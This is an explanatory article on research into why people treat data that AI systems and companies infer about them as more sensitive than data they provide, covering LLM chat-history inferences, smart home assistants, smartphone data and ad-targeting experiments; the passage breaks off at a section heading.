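# Why people treat data inferred by AI systems as more sensitive than data they provide

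## What is inferred data, and how does it differ from data people provide?

Inferred data is information about a person that a system works out from other information, without the person having stated it. A credit score that a lender calculates from someone's repayment history is inferred data. So is a chatbot's conclusion, based on a few questions about night feeds, that the person asking has a new baby. People generate the material for such inferences throughout the day, through messages, photos, purchases and the use of household devices. AI systems that can process ordinary language and images draw on far more of this material than older software could.

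The distinction matters to privacy researchers because people draw privacy boundaries, or limits on who may know something about them, around what a system infers about them as well as what they typed or said. It is harder to establish whether people mind the inferences more, partly because studies differ in how they define "inference" and "sensitive".

### Provided, observed and inferred data

The World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011) sorted personal data into three types by origin, a division that later privacy work adopted. Volunteered data is what people create and explicitly share, such as a social network profile. Researchers also call it "provided", "stated" or "declared" data. Observed data is a record of what people do, such as a phone's location logged by a network. Inferred data comes from analysing the other two types, such as a credit score.

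In a 2014 paper for the OECD, Martin Abrams of the Information Accountability Foundation, a policy research group, kept the categories of provided, observed and inferred data and added derived data, which comes from simple processing. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained the difference between derived and inferred data with examples in *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection* (2017). A shop that calculates a customer's profitability from the number of visits and the items bought has derived data. A model that finds correlations across datasets and uses them to predict someone's future health produces inferred data, which is less certain because it rests on probabilities.

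Abrams also rated how aware people tend to be of each kind of data. The table below condenses his ratings, which the OECD reproduced in *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data*.

| Kind of data | How it arises | Examples | Awareness, in Abrams's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | A person knowingly gives it | Registration forms, social network posts | High |
| Observed | A system records what a person does | Website cookies, loyalty cards, sensors in a car, time paused over one spot on a screen | Medium to low |
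| Derived | A system makes a simple calculation | Average purchase per visit | Medium to low |
| Inferred | A system draws a conclusion by statistical analysis | Fraud scores, risk of developing a disease | Low |

The OECD merged derived data back into inferred data, and most attitude studies don't treat derived data as a separate category either. The OECD also distinguished the types by who plays the active role. People actively supply provided data. When data is observed, the person is passive and the organisation that controls the data is active. When data is inferred, the active party is whoever processes the data, and the person typically has little idea of the results.

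The categories are less clearly separated in practice than in the table. Abrams classed credit card purchases as provided data and loyalty cards as observed data, so one trip to the supermarket can produce both. Gómez Ortega, Bourgeois and Kortuem (2023), in *What is Sensitive About (Sensitive) Data?*, counted the time-stamped recordings that voice assistants keep as observed data, although the user speaks every request on purpose. That seems right, because a user who asks for an alarm means to set the alarm, and the dated log of her alarms is a by-product. But it means the same data can count as provided in one survey and observed in another.

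### From a sick-leave email to a conclusion about someone

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can infer new data about people from what they type. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes a person's exported ChatGPT history and shows what an LLM can conclude from it. In the paper's example, a user named Alice asks for help editing a sick-leave note to her manager, says she can send a client handoff tonight, and mentions that she woke up with a fever again.

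The system first extracts facts: she asked for help with the note, she offered to send the handoff, and the fever has come back. Each fact links to a message, so she could check it against her own words.

In the second step, the system combines those facts with general knowledge about offices and illness to infer two things she didn't write. It infers that she may feel work pressure while sick, because she offered to work through a fever, and that she may have an ongoing health problem, because she used the word "again". The tool gave the conclusion about work pressure a confidence of 78%. Even a bare request for a sick-leave email, without the fever or handoff, would let a model guess at her role, her health and how she gets on with her manager.

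Monteiro and colleagues describe the gap between the steps using information theory. The mutual information between the message and the conclusion, which is roughly how far the message alone narrows down the answer, is low. Knowledge about how people generally behave supplies the rest, so the second step can fail even when the first succeeds. If she offered the handoff because she wanted it off her desk before a long weekend, the extracted fact would still be true, but the conclusion about pressure would be false.

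The first step corresponds roughly to what companies call memory, the notes about a user that a chatbot stores and draws on in later conversations. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) compares long-term memory to a filing cabinet and distinguishes it from user modelling, in which a system analyses patterns in someone's behaviour to predict personal details or preferences, sometimes compressing the result into a string of numbers that is hard to inspect. Monteiro and colleagues reserve "memory" for the stored fact and "inference" for concluding something the user did not state. Some earlier privacy work used "inference" for both steps, so its figures for what models can "infer" may include facts the writer stated outright.

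A chatbot can infer something about a user while answering a question and not store it. It can also store information without inferring anything, as when a user asks it to remember a dietary preference. If someone deletes a stored inference but keeps the messages it came from, the system can make the same inference again.

Deployed products mix inferred data with data people provide. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from people who had donated their conversation histories. ChatGPT saves some memories when users ask and others on its own, and the researchers found an explicit request for only 4% of the entries. They searched for trigger words such as "remember" and "store", which would miss requests worded differently, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain much of it. About half the entries contained psychological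 information, such as one user's fear of failure over major career decisions.

An entry like that could be provided data or an inference, depending on the conversation it came from. If the user wrote "I'm terrified of failing at this", the entry paraphrases provided data. If he only asked, five times in a week, whether he should turn down a promotion, the same entry is an inference. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what users had said, so most stored memories are probably closer to the first case. A user who reads the entry on the memory page would have to go back to the conversation to find out which it was.

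### Conclusions from homes and phones

Household devices also collect observed data. For example, a smart home assistant, a voice-controlled device that also runs the lights, might log the bedroom lamp going off at 23:10, 23:20 and 23:15 over three nights, and the kitchen light coming on at 06:25, 06:30 and 06:35 the following mornings. The averages are 23:15 and 06:30. Abrams would call these derived data, since anyone with the log would calculate the same figures. Treating the seven and a quarter hours between them as sleep is an inference, because it assumes that people are asleep when the house is dark.

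A system can infer more from a longer log. Switching on a kitchen light once reveals almost nothing, but a light on at three in the morning, four nights running, could mean insomnia, a new baby or a change of shift. A system that also holds the shopping list might be able to tell which, even though nobody in the house told it anything about sleep. Voice requests work the same way. Gómez Ortega and colleagues point out that a weather question, a six o'clock alarm and a podcast request together show roughly where someone lives, when she gets up and what she does first. Electricity use alone may be enough to describe a household. The ICO cites work by Britain's Office for National Statistics on whether smart-meter readings could predict how many people live in a home and whether they include children or older people.

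Earlier research that Monteiro and colleagues review shows that language models can infer sensitive attributes from people's text and images, and personality traits from their chatbot conversations. Phones hold richer material, and Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what models could infer from it in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. Their app sent ten photos, the calendar, the contacts and the current location of each of 465 US adults to two openly available models. The models concluded from a calendar entry for an ultrasound that someone might be pregnant, from organisation names in a contact list that someone was probably a member of the Mormon church, and from a screenshot that someone had bet on a football game. They also correctly identified one user's attention deficit disorder and the drug the user was taking for it. Some inferences were about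 a relative or a child who had never installed the app.

Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and a further 16.7% somewhat accurate; nearly a third were wrong to some degree. These figures slightly overstate the system's accuracy, because some inferences were so general (a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income) that many people would agree with them. But the researchers used models from 2024 and limited the photos to ten and the computing time to three minutes, so a company with newer models and years of a user's photos should do better.

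### How studies measure sensitivity

Researchers cannot measure sensitivity from the data alone, so they ask people for ratings or look at what they choose. A common rating is perceived privacy risk, which is how risky a person says a use of data is, usually on a seven-point scale. In *Privacy across the boundary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used perceived risk in a survey of 412 Chinese users of home assistants because they reasoned that it shows how users think about a system when deciding whether to trust it. Perceived risk is an opinion, so a high rating does not show that harm is likely.

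Other studies measure comfort. Monteiro and colleagues had 18 ChatGPT users rate their comfort with inferences from their own histories on a five-point scale, and separately rate the inferences' accuracy, usefulness, intrusiveness and surprise. Willingness to share is a third measure. Radway and colleagues asked participants, before and after they saw the inferences, how comfortable they would be giving a social media company their photos, calendar, contacts and location. Consent choices instead record a decision to allow or refuse a particular use, such as when someone chooses on their phone whether an app may see their photos.

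A person can give answers that differ across these measures without being confused. For example, a woman may feel uneasy that the assistant has worked out her sleep pattern from the lamp log, expect no harm from it, and still press "allow" because she likes the lights to dim at eleven. Her comfort and risk ratings are both low, but she consents. A researcher who measured only comfort would call the inference sensitive, while one who measured only consent would call it welcome. Researchers call the general gap between stated concern and actual behaviour the privacy paradox, and Zhang and colleagues mention it as a limitation of their own ratings.

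The smartphone study may also have missed the people most likely to object. Everyone who rated an inference had already let the app see at least ten photos and thirty contacts for a payment of $15, and about half of the eligible recruits did not accept or did not consent. However, the participants scored about as high on a standard privacy-concern questionnaire as people in earlier research, which is some reassurance.

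People's answers may also depend on what researchers show them. Earlier studies showed voice assistant users one recording at a time and found that they did not consider the recordings sensitive. Gómez Ortega and colleagues suspected that this format was partly responsible, and most of the 17 users they interviewed changed their view once they saw patterns and inferences alongside single requests. Averages can also mislead. Monteiro and colleagues report high average comfort, though 14 of their 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

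Researchers sometimes judge how sensitive an inference is without asking the person it describes. They can count how many inferences fall into the special categories of data listed in European data protection law, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. They can also use a model. Monteiro and colleagues had one score each inference for sensitivity so that participants would see the most sensitive ones. The conclusion about Alice's work pressure scored 84%, though Alice herself might not consider it sensitive. The team treats these scores as estimates for choosing what to display.

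### Two theories of privacy

Two theories appear in most of the studies that try to explain these ratings. One is communication privacy management theory, which the communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed to explain how people decide what to reveal to each other and what to keep back. Some papers, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, call it privacy boundary theory. It assumes that people regard private information as their own property. When they share it, the other person becomes a co-owner, and the two need rules about how much the co-owner gets to know, who else may know, and what the co-owner may do with the information.

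Suppose Maria tells her sister she has applied for a job abroad. She leaves out the salary, asks her sister not to mention it to their parents, and says she will tell everyone else herself. Maria owns the information, her sister now co-owns it, and Maria's requests are the rules for sharing it. If her sister reveals it at dinner, Petronio calls the result boundary turbulence, and Maria will probably tell her less next time. The rules people set depend on their culture, their motives, the setting, the type of information and how they weigh risks against benefits. Researchers have since applied the theory to machines. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat the user of a home assistant as the owner of the information and the assistant as a co-owner whom the user has authorised.

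Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting. Each flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass). Gómez Ortega and colleagues give the example of a woman who might be comfortable with Google's staff reviewing the audio from her Google Assistant if she has opted in. She is the subject, the Assistant is the sender, the staff are the recipient, the recordings are the type of information, and her opting in is the transmission principle. If the recipient were the police instead, and everything else stayed the same, the flow would violate her privacy. Survey researchers use the theory similarly, writing short scenarios, changing one element at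 a time, and asking people how acceptable each version is.

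## What have users of home assistants said about inferred habits, routines and home life?

Zhang and colleagues claim that people want privacy for what a home assistant infers about them as well as for what they tell it. Their study of Chinese adults, presented in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, combines focus groups, a survey and interviews. The interviews support the claim much better than the survey does.

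### Focus groups, survey and interviews

The researchers used the focus groups to find out what makes a home assistant seem risky. The 21 participants were young adults, with an average age of 23, who all owned at least one assistant. In six groups, they spent 20 minutes listing factors on their own and then compared their lists. They most often mentioned how far the data travels (14 mentions), how sensitive the information is (13) and who receives it (12). The researchers had told the groups that privacy risks could include "activity inference attacks", in which someone works out what a household is doing from its data. Even so, participants mostly talked about where data went, and by sensitivity they mostly meant data about the body and details that identify a person.

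To decide what the survey should cover, the team listed 64 things a home assistant can do and the data each one uses. They kept 23 functions that need an outside company, such as calling a taxi, shopping and recommending films. They dropped those that the device can largely handle itself, including every function for controlling household equipment such as lights, air conditioning, robot vacuums and smart mattresses. An assistant could learn a lot about home life from those devices, so the survey has no ratings for some of the most likely sources of inference. The team then paired the 23 functions with the data they use, which gave 72 combinations, such as location for calling a taxi or the layout of the home for a voice game.

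The researchers recruited 520 people for the survey and excluded 108 who failed quality checks. Most of the remaining 412 were between 26 and 45, and four in five had a bachelor's degree. Participants did not need to own an assistant. Each person rated the privacy risk of 35 to 40 of the combinations from 1 (least risky) to 7 (most risky), with a separate rating for each place the data might go.

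The researchers varied how far the data travelled (it stayed on the device, moved between devices in the home, or went out over the internet) and who received it (nobody, the company that provides the assistant, or third parties). Respondents then rated the internet condition again with encryption, and the provider and third-party conditions again with anonymised data. The researchers later interviewed 40 respondents about their ratings.

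### Data that leaves the home

Respondents gave an average risk rating of 4.59 to data that stayed on the device, 4.55 to data that moved around the home and 4.89 to data sent over the internet. Sharing data with the provider was rated 4.66, and sharing it with third parties 4.85. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern for data movement non-linear, because ratings rose only when data left the home. The rises were statistically significant in all five groups of functions, and the researchers found no significant differences by age, gender or education.

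These are small rises on a seven-point scale, though, and even data that never left the device scored above the midpoint of 4. The instructions are probably part of the reason. The researchers told respondents to consider all possible harmful uses, such as illegal trading, excessive profiling, data breaches and tracking. Someone with that list in mind is unlikely to give anything a 1 or a 2. Almost every average in the paper falls between 4.3 and 5.3, so no one kind of data stands out much.

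The interviews help explain why participants cared whether data left the home. They described the home as a private space, and one compared sending data out of it to letting something unknown in. Another felt some control over data inside the home and none once it had left. Participants were wary of the provider but accepted it. They saw third parties as "strangers", and one compared the arrangement to hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into the house. Another pointed out that there would be nobody to contact if something went wrong at an unknown company.

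Their suspicion had some basis. The researchers read the public documentation for ten assistants and found that the companies behind five of them reported sharing all the data they collected with third parties. Only one company said it shared none.

British users make similar distinctions. *Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2022) surveyed 1,314 voice assistant owners in the UK about hypothetical assistants that worked offline, used the vendor's own online services, or used other developers' services. Participants had privacy reservations about any service that went online, whoever ran it, but their security reservations were mainly about other developers' services. Users in both countries therefore distinguish between data that stays in the home and data that leaves it, but for privacy, UK users distinguish less clearly between the provider and other companies. Zhang and colleagues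 suggest that Chinese family culture may strengthen the distinction between home and outside, but they did not test this, and the British results give some reason to doubt that culture explains much of that distinction.

### Routines and the layout of the home

Zhang and colleagues single out two kinds of data in the survey as inferred: the home environment, which an assistant might pick up during a voice game, and a person's routine, which it might derive from schedules when recommending activities. Respondents rated the risk over the internet at 5.00 for the home environment and 4.94 for schedule planning, and the risk with third parties at 4.99 and 4.91. All four ratings were significantly higher than those for the same data inside the home or with the provider, and the researchers concluded that people see these inferences as highly sensitive.

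In the interviews, one participant described such inferences as personal matters that other people should not know. Another was disgusted by the idea of a detailed profile and said it would spoil using the assistant. Drawing on communication privacy management theory, the researchers interpret these comments as a sign that people who feel they own what they tell an assistant also feel they own the conclusions it draws.

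One participant had not thought of a smart light's energy data as private until they realised that it could reveal when someone sleeps. They then felt "more vulnerable overall". The data had not changed, but the participant now knew what a company could conclude from it. They would probably have rated the data's sensitivity differently before and after realising this.

Another interviewee thought it made no sense for smart lightbulb data to end up with an insurance company, even if anonymised. An insurer would have little use for the data except to infer something from it, such as how often the house is empty, so this is probably an objection to inference too. But a participant who called it "unreasonable" for a voice game to request data about the home was objecting that the game asked for more than it needed, which would be true even if nobody inferred anything from the data.

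Earlier interviews found the same unease about devices that can infer more. Participants in *Strangers in the Room* (2020) worried least about simple motion detectors and most about cameras that might recognise faces. One accepted a camera that could detect a person, but thought that "if it can sense who it is, that would be a bit freaky". Another worried about learning too much about their own family: "I wouldn't really want to know what my wife was up to". Home data nearly always describes several people, so one person's assistant can infer things about everyone else in the house. Zhang and colleagues asked each respondent only about their own view of the risk, and acknowledge that their study leaves out shared households.

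### Encryption and anonymisation

Respondents saw more risk in sending data over the internet than in keeping it in the home, but when the data was encrypted, they rated the two about the same in all five groups of functions. Interviewees pointed out, however, that encryption protects data only while it is being sent, and that the recipient can decrypt it and do what they like with it. This limit matters more for inferences than for most other risks, because the company that receives the data usually draws the inferences.

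Respondents rated anonymised data that stayed with the provider about as risky as data that stayed on the device. When anonymised data went to third parties, they rated it riskier than data on the device in four of the five groups of functions. They did not trust unknown companies to follow the rules, and one said that data that is anonymous today "might not be anonymous tomorrow".

How much anonymisation helped also depended on the data. For sharing with third parties, anonymisation lowered the rating by 0.22 for the history an assistant uses when sending emails and by 0.15 for location in online shopping. It lowered the rating by only 0.05 for account details in health advice and 0.01 for personal preferences in a sound game.

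Two people in the 40 interviews doubted that data about a home could be anonymised at all. One could not think how anyone would do it, short of generating a replacement home. The other thought that a home's layout and sounds identify it by themselves, and that anonymising them would be like "putting tape over a crack". Layout alone may be less identifying than this interviewee thought, since flats in the same block often share a floor plan. But while a shopping list with the name removed could belong to thousands of people, a floor plan, a record of voices and a daily timetable would together fit very few homes. The researchers did not test whether anyone could identify a home from anonymised data.

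### Were respondents rating inferences?

Zhang and colleagues published one complete survey item, translated from Chinese. Respondents read that a function for recommending films, venues or activities "may collect your historical information", because past choices are crucial for future recommendations, and then rate the risk of collecting that information. The item doesn't mention that the assistant might infer things from their history that they never told it. The closest the published text comes to inference is a mention of personalised recommendations in the introduction to the function and the inclusion of profiling in the general instructions' list of harms.

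The published list of the 72 combinations has the same problem. It contains labels such as "home layout", "schedule", "preference" and "daily routine", with no indication of how the assistant gets the information. The researchers treat the schedule rating as a rating of inferred routines, but most people would probably think of a schedule as the appointments they had dictated to the assistant, which is provided data. A respondent who gave it a 5 may have been thinking of a dentist's appointment, not of an assistant that had worked out when the house was empty. Home layout is more ambiguous, since a user can describe the rooms during set-up or the device can map them.

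The ratings don't separate inferred data from other data either. The table compares the two supposedly inferred kinds with the average for all data.

| Where the data goes | All data | Home environment | Schedule planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the internet | 4.89 | 5.00 | 4.94 |
| To third parties | 4.85 | 4.99 | 4.91 |

The gap is between 0.05 and 0.14 of a point. The significant differences the researchers report are between places the data might go, for example between a home layout that stays in the home and one that goes over the internet. Ratings for other data also rose when it left the home, so the rise can't be evidence about inference in particular.

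Some provided data scored as high or higher. Respondents rated payment details for online shopping, which shoppers enter knowingly, at 5.28. Location for calling a taxi scored 5.00 over the internet, the same as the home environment. Communications had the highest average of any data group, at 4.89, and much of that group is messages and contacts that people supply themselves.

The survey can't show whether people mind an inference more than the same fact provided directly, because it doesn't compare the two. A fair test would, for example, ask some respondents to rate the risk of an assistant that infers their bedtime from their lights, and others to rate the risk of telling it their bedtime.

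The survey may also understate how much people mind. Interviews for *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) found people unaware that temperature readings or a record of the front door opening could reveal their routines. Zhang and colleagues found that perceived risk was higher for data that respondents knew the assistant collected. If knowing about collection raises perceived risk, knowing about inference might raise it too, but respondents who read only the word "collect" had no particular reason to think about inference.

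Forstmann, Giaretta and Renoux (2020), in *Users' Concern for Privacy in Context-Aware Reasoning Systems*, showed 287 US adults descriptions of 13 sensors for the home or the body. Half of them also read what a system could infer, for example that someone is showering when the bathroom gets warmer and more humid. The people who read this were slightly more concerned about who could get the data, but the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .04). They were no more concerned about having the sensors at all.

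The information may have had little effect because participants already expected it. When the researchers asked how much someone could infer from simple measurements, both groups averaged about 7.2 out of 9. People who believed that more could be inferred worried more about companies and public bodies seeing their data. This correlation doesn't show that the belief caused the worry, because people who are generally suspicious of technology would probably score high on both.

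The explanation of inference had a small effect on concern, and who received the data had a much larger one. On a seven-point scale of concern, participants averaged 1.82 when only they could see the readings, 3.67 when relatives or doctors could, and 5.64 when private or public organisations could. This is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found about third parties. The differences are also much larger than any in the Chinese survey. The 2020 participants used more of the scale, perhaps because they rated how concerned they would be without seeing a list of the worst possible harms.

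Participants in the experiment minded other people seeing data from home sensors, such as motion and door sensors, a little more than data from body sensors, such as heart rate monitors. The gap was widest when the people seeing the data were relatives or doctors. Forstmann and colleagues suggest that home sensors reveal who is in the house and what they are doing, and that a relative could confront someone about it. They also point out that relatives and doctors could use body data in a medical emergency, which may have made participants more willing to share it.

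Zhang and colleagues' interviews are better evidence about inference than their survey. None of the ten questions in the published interview script mentions inference, so participants who brought up profiles or sleep patterns probably did so without much prompting. But the researchers quote only a few such comments and don't report how many of the 40 participants made them. The interviews show that some users consider inferences private, but not how common that view is or whether inferences bother those users more than facts they provide.

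### Google Assistant users and their own records

Gómez Ortega and colleagues came closer to measuring inference because their participants judged data from their own lives. An earlier study of single recordings, by Malkin, Deatrick, Tong and colleagues (2019), found that smart speaker owners did not consider their own recordings especially sensitive but strongly opposed letting third parties or advertisers use them.

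In 2022 Gómez Ortega and colleagues invited Google Assistant users to download their stored records and donate them. Twenty-two people, mostly in the European Union and South America, donated more than 8,000 records in total. The most common requests were for lights, alarms and music. Seventeen donors then agreed to an interview. For each one, the researchers prepared a display with a few audio clips, followed by charts of the person's requests by hour and by day of the week. Interviewees rated how sensitive each kind of information was, from −2 (completely sensitive) to +2 (completely not sensitive).

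| What interviewees rated | Average score |
|---|---|
| Saying "OK Google" to train the device | 1.31 |
| A playful request, such as asking for a joke | 1.21 |
| An ordinary request, such as turning on the lights | 0.79 |
| A pattern across many requests | −0.25 |
| A recording the device made by mistake | −0.45 |
| An inference from many requests | −0.58 |

Ratings of an ordinary request and an inference differ by 1.37 points on a scale that spans four. One interviewee compared the data to a PIN, saying he would happily give anyone one digit but not all four. Another saw that her requests to turn lights on and off showed when she was home, and thought a burglar could use that. A third realised that the log might contain a pattern of their sex life, because he and his partner changed the lights before and after sex.

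This is the best evidence from home assistants that people find inferences more sensitive than the requests behind them, but the two differ in content as well as in origin. "Turn on the lights" reveals almost nothing, while a conclusion about when someone is out reveals a lot, and it would reveal just as much if they had told the assistant their working hours. Interviewees also worked out many of the conclusions themselves from the charts, so they were not reacting to something Google had inferred and stored. They saw the single clips before the charts, which may have encouraged them to treat each step as more serious than the last.

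Interviewees rated recordings made by mistake, when nobody had said the wake phrase, almost as sensitive as inferences and more sensitive than patterns, even though these recordings contained no inference. They also objected to clips in which they had been drunk or half asleep. Inferences, mistaken recordings and these clips all involve information that people did not realise they were giving away. The interviewees may have been reacting to that lack of awareness more than to the inference itself.

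Interviewees did not necessarily refuse to share inferences they rated as sensitive. On a similar scale, where +2 meant completely acceptable, they rated sharing an inference with a partner at 1.67, with researchers at 1.22 and with colleagues at 0.44. The researchers did not ask about advertisers or other companies, the recipients that worried Zhang and colleagues' participants most, so the scores don't measure how people would feel about companies having an inference. The interviewees had already sent their records to a university, so they were probably more comfortable with sharing than most users.

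Sixteen of the 17 interviewees reached what the researchers call a tipping point, when data that had seemed harmless began to seem sensitive or intimate. Eight reached it when they saw the patterns and inferences. The other eight had reached it earlier, three when they realised that Google had kept the recordings, four when they noticed personal details in individual clips, and one on hearing a recording the device had made by mistake.

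## Do people mind an inference more than the same fact given directly?

Gómez Ortega and colleagues' interviewees rated an inference as more sensitive than an ordinary request, but the inference also revealed more. To find out whether people mind the inference itself, researchers have to keep the fact the same and change only how the company learned it. In the experiment that came closest to this, people minded the inference more, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Other studies suggest that the gap depends a lot on what is inferred, whether it is right and who receives it.

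### What a fair test needs

Suppose a shop knows that a customer is pregnant, either because she signed up for its baby registry or because it inferred the pregnancy from a change in what she was buying. A fair test would keep the fact (the pregnancy), the recipient (the shop) and the purpose (sending her coupons) the same, and ask people how acceptable each version is. If they object more to the inference, the source of the knowledge must be the reason.

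Real cases rarely isolate people's reaction to the inference itself. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) describes how the American retailer Target sent pregnancy coupons to a teenager based on her recent purchases. Target had correctly inferred that she was pregnant, but her family hadn't known. People appalled by the story may have objected to the inference, or to her family finding out. Her family could have found out from the same coupons if she had told Target herself.

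Accuracy is harder to control, because people who state their age usually get it right and a system that infers it may not. If researchers tell participants that the inference is correct, they isolate the effect of the source but remove one of the main ways inferred data differs from provided data in ordinary life. If they don't mention accuracy, some participants will assume the system makes mistakes and rate it lower for that reason.

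Most of the experiments below compare something people said with something a company inferred from observing their clicks or movements, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of being watched. The ad experiments don't cover conclusions a chatbot draws from what someone typed to it.

### The same facts, stated and inferred

Kim and colleagues wanted to know which ways of targeting ads people accept. They listed 30 practices, drawing on their knowledge of the industry, the options that Google and Facebook offer advertisers, and the explanations that 79 Facebook users found attached to ads in their feeds. Then they asked 149 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Facebook should show them ads based on each practice.

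The researchers grouped the practices using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds sets of items people tend to rate alike, instead of sorting them in advance. After they dropped seven items that fitted no clear pattern, the remaining 23 fell into four groups: activity on Facebook, activity on other websites, attributes the person had stated, and attributes Facebook had inferred. So participants' ratings separated stated from inferred information, without anyone asking them to make that distinction.

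Gender, age, relationship status, sexual orientation and family members each appeared as both stated and inferred data. For example, one item was "my gender that I stated on my profile", and another was the gender Facebook had inferred from the person's use of the site. The fact, the recipient and the purpose were the same in both. Participants gave the stated items an average of 4.08 and the inferred items 3.11, a statistically significant difference.

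The match isn't perfect, because the inferred group also contained a sixth item, location inferred from a computer's IP address (the number that identifies it on the internet), while location stated on a profile was grouped with activity on Facebook. This difference can't explain the gap. Even if every participant had given the inferred location item a 1, the other five inferred items would average only about 3.5, assuming the group score is a plain average.

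Participants may have exaggerated the difference because they rated both versions in one sitting and could see what the researchers were contrasting. In a later check that avoided this problem, Kim and colleagues asked 70 people about ads based on either stated or inferred information, with each person judging only one kind. The average acceptability rating was 4.55 for stated information and 3.54 for inferred information, again a gap of about one point.

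On average, participants were neutral about Facebook using information they had stated (4.08, almost exactly the middle of the scale). They objected to ads based on inferences (3.11) about as much as to ads based on their activity on other websites (3.05).

### What an admitted inference does to an ad

Opinions about how Facebook should behave might not affect what people do, so Kim and colleagues tested whether interest in a product falls when an ad comes with an explanation that people find unacceptable.

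They began with data from other websites. In their second study, 449 people browsed a list of ten films, either inside the survey or in a separate browser window, and then saw an ad for a made-up online bookshop. Some read that the ad was based on their clicks within the survey, some that it was based on their clicks on a third-party site, and some got no explanation.

In the third study, which dealt with inference, the researchers asked 348 people for three details for a shopper profile, chosen at random from gender, age, education, relationship status and student status. Participants then read that marketers can use information people volunteer, or infer other things from their internet connection and clicks. After an unrelated task, they saw an ad for an online art gallery. One group read that the ad was based on information they had stated, another that it was based on information "we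 inferred about you", and a third read no explanation. In both studies, participants rated their interest in visiting the site and in buying from it, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

| Explanation shown with the ad | Interest in the bookshop (1–7) | Interest in the gallery (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.96 |
| Clicks on the same site | 3.56 | – |
| Clicks on another site | 2.83 | – |
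| Information the person stated | – | 3.10 |
| Information the company inferred | – | 2.52 |

Interest in the gallery was 0.58 of a point lower when people read that the ad was based on an inference than when they read that it was based on what they had stated. That is a drop of nearly a fifth, or a little over a third of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call a small to medium effect. The inference explanation also lowered interest by 0.44 of a point compared with no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant. Using data from another website reduced interest in the bookshop more, by 0.73 of a point compared with data from the same site and by just over a full point compared with no explanation.

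Telling people that an ad was based on information they had stated did not help the ad. The difference between 3.10 and 2.96 could easily be due to chance. On these results, advertisers who rely on inferences do better if they don't disclose them.

This study is a less fair test than the first because it did not keep the fact constant. People in the stated group knew they had disclosed three fairly harmless details. People in the inferred group didn't know what the researchers had concluded, and they had just read that it could come from their internet connection and clicks, so they could imagine anything from their age to their debts. Some of the drop may come from not knowing what the company knew. That is a reasonable objection to inference, but it is different from objecting when the fact is known.

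Kim and colleagues also tried to rule out the possibility that people simply expected ads based on inferences to be worse. They asked 114 other people how well an ad based on stated or inferred information would fit their needs. The average was 4.86 for stated information and 4.54 for inferred information, and the difference was not statistically significant. The stated average was still higher, though, and how well an ad fits someone's needs is only a rough measure of how accurately it reflects them.

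### Privacy concern and trust

To explain the drop, the researchers asked participants which mattered more to them when judging the ad, on a scale from 1 (privacy) to 10 (personalisation). All three groups in the gallery study leaned towards privacy. Those who had read about an inference leaned furthest, with an average of 3.46, against 4.15 for the stated group and 4.07 for those who saw no explanation. (Kim and colleagues describe the scores as reversed, so that a higher number means more concern, but these averages fit their conclusion only on the original scale.)

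They concluded that concern for privacy accounts for some of the lost interest. They estimated this indirect effect at −0.17, which would be less than a third of the 0.58 drop. But the article reports the same estimate and standard error for three studies with different participants and ads, and the same confidence interval for two of them. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. It is plausible that people lose interest in the gallery because they feel their privacy is at stake, but the estimate of how much this explains is unreliable.

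In the fourth study, the researchers asked Facebook users to open the explanation of why they were seeing the first ad in their feed. The 414 people who did this correctly then recorded whether the ad was based on their activity on Facebook, their activity elsewhere, information they had stated, or something Facebook had inferred, which the researchers described as "guessed". Each acceptable source added a point to the ad's score and each unacceptable one took a point away. About 63% thought their ad used something they had stated, 25% thought it used an inference, and 23% weren't sure whether Facebook had inferred anything.

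Each extra point on this score was associated with about 0.3 of a point more interest in the ad. The link was stronger among people who trusted Facebook, though one might expect trust to make people more relaxed about how a company gets its information. It was not statistically significant among people whose trust was below about 3.6 out of 7. Perhaps people who distrust a company assume the worst about all its ads.

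This study can't isolate the effect of inference because its score combines inferences with data from other websites. Facebook also chose the ads, so the ads based on stated interests may have been for things people liked more.

Kim and colleagues' last two experiments, run in 2017, tested real customers on websites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points. They chose these sites because people tend to trust companies whose programmes they have joined. For two weeks, one site headed its product suggestions either "Recommended" or "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". Among its 9,079 users, the longer heading slightly raised the click rate on the suggestions, from 0.09 to 0.10, and people spent more time and money on them. The other site, with 1,862 users, tested "Recommended based on what you've shared with us". That heading raised the click rate from 0.08 to 0.12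 but did not increase spending.

Neither site told anyone that it had inferred something personal, so the field experiments don't directly test how people react to such inferences. But a suggestion based on clicks is an inference about what someone might want to buy. Customers of a company they trusted responded well when it explained in a heading where the suggestion came from. They might have responded differently if the company had written that it thought they were divorced.

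In *Why am I seeing this?*, Verenkotte and Spann (2023) tested explanations in a later online experiment with 400 people. Personalisation made people more likely to say they would click when they found the ad relevant, and less likely when they found it intrusive. Intrusiveness put people off more when they got no explanation of how the advertiser had used their information.

Verenkotte and Spann's result fits the field experiments, in which explanations helped. It is harder to reconcile with the gallery study, where an ad without an explanation did as well as one that cited stated information and better than one that disclosed an inference. Both findings can hold if an explanation reassures people as long as it doesn't reveal something they object to. But Verenkotte and Spann's result is about whether people got an explanation, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that people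 mind inferred information more than stated information.

### Letting a recommender use answers and inferences

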